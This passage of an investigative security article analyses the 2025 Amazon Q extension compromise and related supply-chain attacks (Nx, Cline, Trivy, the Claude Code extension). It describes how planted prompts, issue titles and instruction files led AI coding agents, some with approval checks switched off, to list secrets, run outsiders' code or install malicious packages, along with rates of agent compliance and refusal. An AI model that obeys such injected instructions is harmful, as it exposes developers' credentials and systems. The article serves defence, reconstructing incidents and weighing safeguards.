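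AWS may well have done this work, since it advised customers to search their own logs for signs of the same theft. In January 2026 it reported the result of such a search concerning the faulty filters that Wiz had found. It has never published a comparable statement about the July tokens, so customers have only the spokesperson's word "confirmed" to rely on.

### Bargury's five questions and the deleted GitHub material

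Security researchers told The Stack that customers deserved a full post-mortem explaining publicly what went wrong, how AWS found it and what it changed. The Stack published Bargury's five questions to AWS after the two bulletins of 25 July, so he was asking for information those bulletins had left out.

| Bargury's question | What AWS has published |
|---|---|
| When did the attacker take the two tokens, and where are the pull requests? | No date and no pull requests |
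| What could the token do, and did it work across all of AWS's GitHub repositories? | It could write to the extension's repository and was "inappropriately scoped"; AWS has not described its full reach |
| Which AWS repositories were open to the CodeBuild weakness, and for how long? | Two names in July 2025 and four more in January 2026, the latter for faulty filters; no periods of exposure |
| AWS had GitHub delete issues from its repositories. What else did it ask GitHub to delete? | No answer |
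| How did AWS find the theft, and which searches did it run? | General advice to review GitHub logs; no searches |

The question AWS has come closest to answering is which repositories were open to attack. Wiz's takeover of the JavaScript SDK repository confirmed Bargury's claim that the problem went beyond the two repositories AWS had named. AWS later checked its other repositories for the filter mistake, but it did not say how many of them had been building strangers' code in the same environment as a token that could change the project.

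Bargury had also ended his original timeline with a list of open questions, which Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* reprints. AWS answered one of them, how the downloader got into the main code, when it disclosed the stolen token. Another was who had caused AWS's automation account to create the tag that hid the payload. The attacker could have created the tag directly if the stolen token belonged to that account. AWS has not said whose token it was, but the one Wiz later took from the JavaScript SDK belonged to another automation account.

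Meanwhile, public traces of the compromise were disappearing. The angry complaint of 13 July and the tag were gone by the time Bargury wrote his first post. In his follow-up on mbgsec, written after AWS had disclosed the CodeBuild theft, he reported that the lkmanka58 account and its repositories were gone too, though he had read the code in one of them the day before. "Evidence are getting deleted fast," he wrote. The Stack said that AWS appeared to be actively removing evidence, including pull requests.

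The complaint and the tag had been in AWS's own repository, so AWS or GitHub very probably removed them. It is less clear who removed the account, since its owner could have closed it. The claim about pull requests has the least support, because Bargury looked for deleted ones from June and found none, and an attacker can hide the harmful part of a pull request without AWS's help.

AWS could have published a description of what it removed, even though it had good reasons for the removals. The downloader fetched the payload from the tag, so if AWS had left the tag up, anyone who made a production build from an old copy of the code could have pulled in the deletion prompt again. Removing abusive posts is routine, and it made sense to hide working attack code while other CodeBuild customers were still exposed. But without a description, outsiders depend on GH Archive and on whatever Bargury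 happened to look up in time, and they cannot check the most important step, the theft.

AWS appears never to have published the post-mortem. On 25 July 2025 it promised to update both bulletins if it had more to share, and the bulletin on the extension still lists that date as its latest revision. Quinn wrote in his follow-up newsletter that AWS needed to revise that bulletin at least once more, because the text gave an unfairly poor impression of the company's security teams. He counted only one update at the time, so he may not have seen the final version.

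AWS does publish detailed accounts of other failures. After a large outage in October 2025, it released a summary that timed the start and end of each stage to the minute and traced the outage to a hidden defect in an automated system. That outage affected customers, whereas the July attack, by AWS's account, harmed nobody. But in a statement about a smaller outage that December, Amazon said that for more than two decades it had put incidents through a review called Correction of Error, "irrespective of customer impact". If it followed that practice here, Amazon already has a written analysis of the July attack, which may well answer most of Bargury's questions.

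## Whether the weakness lay in the AI tool or the build system, and what would prevent a repeat

Matt Moore, chief technology officer of Chainguard, which sells supply-chain security, told The Stack, "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He called the incident a credential leak that someone used to launch a supply-chain attack, and he blamed unmanaged credentials, poor isolation and a lack of layered defences. Nick Frichette of the monitoring company Datadog drew a similar lesson and advised companies to ask who can submit pull requests to them, what automation runs on those requests, and how they secure the accounts that the automation uses.

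The sequence of events supports the view that the weakness lay in the build system. The token theft, the direct commit and the automatic release would all have worked on an extension with no AI in it, and the attacker could have planted ordinary code to delete files.

Quinn made the opposing case most bluntly, writing that an AI tool that can run code, read credentials and connect to cloud services is "a security vulnerability with autocomplete". The best argument for this view is that such an attack is hard to detect. Security software can look for known destructive commands, but a paragraph of English passed to a genuine Amazon program contains none of them. The agent would have produced the commands only after the planted code had passed any scan. Bargury, whose company secures AI agents, shares the concern about agents but does not reject Moore's diagnosis, and he too called the July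 compromise "a sophisticated supply chain attack".

The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as an AI incident because a hacker had compromised an AI system. That label is weak evidence about the cause. The entry, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant*, has a notice that AI generated its text, and it credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, although the attacker's syntax error did so.

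### Was it prompt injection?

The July payload was prompt injection in the broad sense, since no user meant to ask Amazon Q to wipe a computer. But people usually use the term more narrowly, for cases where an agent doing a legitimate job reads hostile text in a file or web page and treats it as a command.

In July, tampered software would have started the agent and supplied the prompt as if the user had typed it, so the agent would not have come across it while reading something else. "Malicious prompt" is therefore a more exact description. Training an agent to distrust the files it reads would not protect against a prompt that arrives as the user's own request.

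### Ordinary code did most of the stealing in the Nx attack

Less than six weeks after the Amazon Q release, another attacker succeeded with the same technique. On 26 August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week, appeared on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Their installation script collected access tokens and other credentials. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found, with approval prompts switched off, and told them to list files likely to contain secrets.

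The break-in itself needed no AI. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own post-mortem, an automated check copied the title of each pull request into a script without making it safe. The attacker wrote commands into a title, the check ran them with write access to the repository, and the attacker used that access to steal Nx's publishing token. AI may have had an earlier part in the story, since Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code generated the flawed check. (Snyk says the packages were live for about 5 hours 20 minutes and Nx says four hours. In Snyk's timeline, npm removed the packages after a little over four hours, and the longer figure runs until someone revoked the accounts' access.)

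The malware uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half of the secrets were still valid. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reported that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, more than 6,700 by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's.

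The agents contributed little to this. GitGuardian found that they wrote the requested list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried to use them, and that some explicitly refused to harvest credentials. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Many attempts failed for other reasons, such as missing credit, faulty settings or default limits on which folders the agent could read. Other agents searched only Nx's own folder. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the 20,000 files uploaded from its sample.

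That is good evidence for Moore's side, though the attacker was still learning. Paul McCarty, head of research at the security company Safety, counted at least four versions of the prompt. In his tests, agents sometimes "ignored the guardrails". His interview appears in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), which wrongly dates the attack to mid-September and attributes the break-in to phishing.

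The Nx figures also help estimate what a working payload might have done in July. Wiz found Amazon Q's command-line agent on about 5% of victims' machines. The share was presumably higher among users of the Amazon Q extension, but many of them would have had no agent for the planted code to start. Some agents would probably have refused the request, since deleting everything is more obviously harmful than listing files.

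### In the Cline attack, an AI agent was the way in

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up Claude to sort the issues, or problem reports, posted in Cline's GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands while handling it. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) showed that instructions in an issue's title could lead Claude to install and run an outsider's code.

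The job that ran Claude had little access to the repository and no publishing credentials, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant altered files in that store, wait for the nightly job to load them, and take the publishing tokens. In *Clinejection*, a post on Khan's research, Willison (2026) calls the first step a prompt injection attack, and the term fits here in its narrow sense.

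On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. It was identical to the previous release except for an instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) recorded roughly 4,000 downloads.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the token theft to an issue opened on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published anything. Bargury concluded that the attacker had copied the method from a public repository where Khan was testing it, and was probably a bug hunter. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was taken. Bargury's reconstruction is still persuasive, because the recovered issue title contains the injected instructions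 and Khan independently found suspicious failures in the nightly job from 31 January.

Cline handled the warning badly. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried three more times to reach the company, and got no substantive reply until he went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the faulty setup within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, however, it deleted the wrong npm token. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that Cline's credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the credentials.

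Cline was quicker to disclose the altered release. It told Khan on 17 February that it had published a security advisory, and a copy in a public vulnerability database, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), followed on 19 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), which was online by 5 March, describes the ignored report and the mistake with the token. Bargury objected to the advisory's low severity rating and to the phrase "unauthorized publication". Cline also maintained that it had delivered no malicious code. That is true of OpenClaw's origins but understates the effect because, as Likhith points out, OpenClaw has broad access to the machine and keeps running after the user removes Cline. Even so, within three weeks Cline had told customers more about the cause than AWS has published about the July compromise.

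The Nx and Cline attacks both began with a title that a stranger had written. In Nx's case, a conventional script ran the title as a command, which programmers can reliably prevent by passing the title to the script purely as data. That separation is much harder with a language model, which takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. This difference is the best evidence that agents add a danger of their own. An attacker who can already run code on a computer gains little from an agent there, as the Nx thefts showed, but an agent may let an attacker who can only post text run code.

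### Flaws in Amazon Q itself

Amazon Q also had weaknesses of this kind, although the July attacker did not use them. In bulletin AWS-2025-019, published on 7 October 2025, AWS acknowledged that instructions hidden in a file could lead Amazon Q to run certain commands without the user's confirmation. Another flaw could leak data through routine network look-ups. AWS stressed that the attacks required the developer to do something, such as open a chat session and have Amazon Q read the malicious file. It fixed the flaws by making Amazon Q ask for confirmation before running the affected commands.

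AWS released the first of those fixes on 17 July 2025, the same day as the compromised version 1.84.0. The fix would not have helped against the payload, which was meant to start the separate command-line agent with its permission checks off.

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-12957, involving MCP servers, which are programs that connect an AI assistant to outside tools. A project folder could contain a settings file naming such a program. When a developer opened the folder and activated Amazon Q, the extension started the program with access to the developer's cloud credentials.

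AWS and Wiz disagree about how much warning the developer got. AWS says the user first had to trust the workspace when prompted, while Wiz says Amazon Q made no such check. The Hacker News (2026) partly reconciles the two accounts by noting that Wiz was also talking about consent for the MCP servers themselves, which Amazon Q did not request before the fix. Amazon Q now shows a warning and lets the developer refuse. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957* reproduces a CISA assessment that records no exploitation.

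The extension ran whatever the file named, so the attacker did not have to deceive a model, even though the flaw was in an AI tool. Wiz lists similar flaws in the AI coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, but also in VS Code itself in 2020 and in an npm extension in 2021. Coding assistants have made this old mistake more common, and more damaging because developers use them while logged in to cloud services.

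### Later attacks with and without a prompt

The closest repeat of the July compromise came on 27 and 28 February 2026, in an extension for Trivy, a widely used security scanner. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers stole a token, took over the project's GitHub repository and published two altered versions on OpenVSX, an open marketplace for editor extensions. HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts* (2026) reports that these versions contained hidden prompts meant to make developers' own AI tools collect data.

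In October 2026 an attacker with similar access used ordinary code instead of an AI prompt. On 29 October a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension collected details about the user's computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. Cursor's *Security notice* put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. Cursor later traced the attack to a key that its supplier Fireworks AI had exposed, according to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026). This was the kind of failure Moore had described, even though the target was an AI product.

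Prompt injection in the narrow sense also still worked that month. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises research by the company Forever Security, which found a hostile instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change its settings and install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the package on the customer's machine. When the researchers reproduced the attack in isolation, Codex ran the specified program in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which followed it in about half of the tests.

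### Which safeguards would have stopped the July attack

AWS could have stopped the July attack without any defence specific to AI.

| Safeguard | Step it blocks | Effect on the July 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Build gate | A stranger's pull request starts a build | Stops it, if the reviewer notices the harmful code |
| Read-only token in test builds | The attacker commits with the stolen token | Stops it |
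| Short-lived token | The attacker keeps a token for later use | Stops it only if the token expired before 13 July |
| Protected branch | Code enters the main branch without an approved pull request | Stops it, unless the token could bypass the rule |
| Required signed commits | Code enters without an accepted signature | Probably stops it, unless the token also let the attacker get commits signed |
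| Comparison of the package with its source | Altered code goes out in a release | Stops it, if a mismatch blocks the release |
| Human approval of agent commands | The agent acts without the user | Does not stop it, because the payload switched approval off |
| Isolation of agents | The agent reaches files and cloud accounts | At most limits the damage |

The read-only token is the most dependable of these because, unlike a build gate, it does not rely on a reviewer's attention.

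Moore put more weight on short-lived credentials. The Nx thefts support him, since Wiz found almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still valid more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories containing them. Whether short-lived credentials would have helped in July depends on when the attacker obtained the token, which AWS has not published. If it was in late June, as the attacker's account suggests, a one-hour token would have expired well before 13 July. But an attacker who is ready can act within the hour. Projects also have to revoke their old tokens, as Cline's mistake showed.

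Moore also thought that protected branches or signed commits might have made the attack impossible. That is probably right, provided the rules also applied to AWS's automation accounts. Projects often exempt those accounts so that releases can run unattended, and the token Wiz later took from the JavaScript SDK could approve pull requests.

Checks on the finished package need more care, because the popular check, for provenance, would have missed the July attack. Provenance is a signed record of the repository and build process that produced a package, and many npm packages carry it. The malicious Nx and Cline releases had none, since the attackers published them directly with stolen tokens, and Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the Cline release within 14 minutes. Version 1.84.0 came out of AWS's real release process, so its provenance would have looked valid. To catch the change,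 AWS would have had to compare the package with the code in the main branch, where the file that the downloader overwrote was still clean.

Nx now publishes through npm's Trusted Publishing, which replaces the stored token with a link between the registry and a project's build process. A person must also approve each release, but manual approval would have helped AWS only if someone had read the commit containing the downloader among the other changes. However, Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a weakness in Trusted Publishing that exposed more than 1,500 packages.

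Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. StepSecurity offers companies a check that holds back npm packages for their first two days. A similar delay for editor extensions would have kept anyone using it from installing version 1.84.0, because AWS replaced that version after 31 and a half hours.

Controls on agents are much more useful against attacks like Cline's. Khan recommended that an agent reading strangers' issues should not be able to run commands or change files, which would have blocked the attack route he found. On a developer's machine, Snyk advises restricting an agent's access to files and the network. But Hall (2026) notes in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an editor extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user, so a malicious extension can bypass a confined agent and delete the files itself. Developers would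 have lost less in July if the cloud credentials on their machines had not had permission to delete live systems. That precaution works whether the commands come from an agent or from ordinary code.
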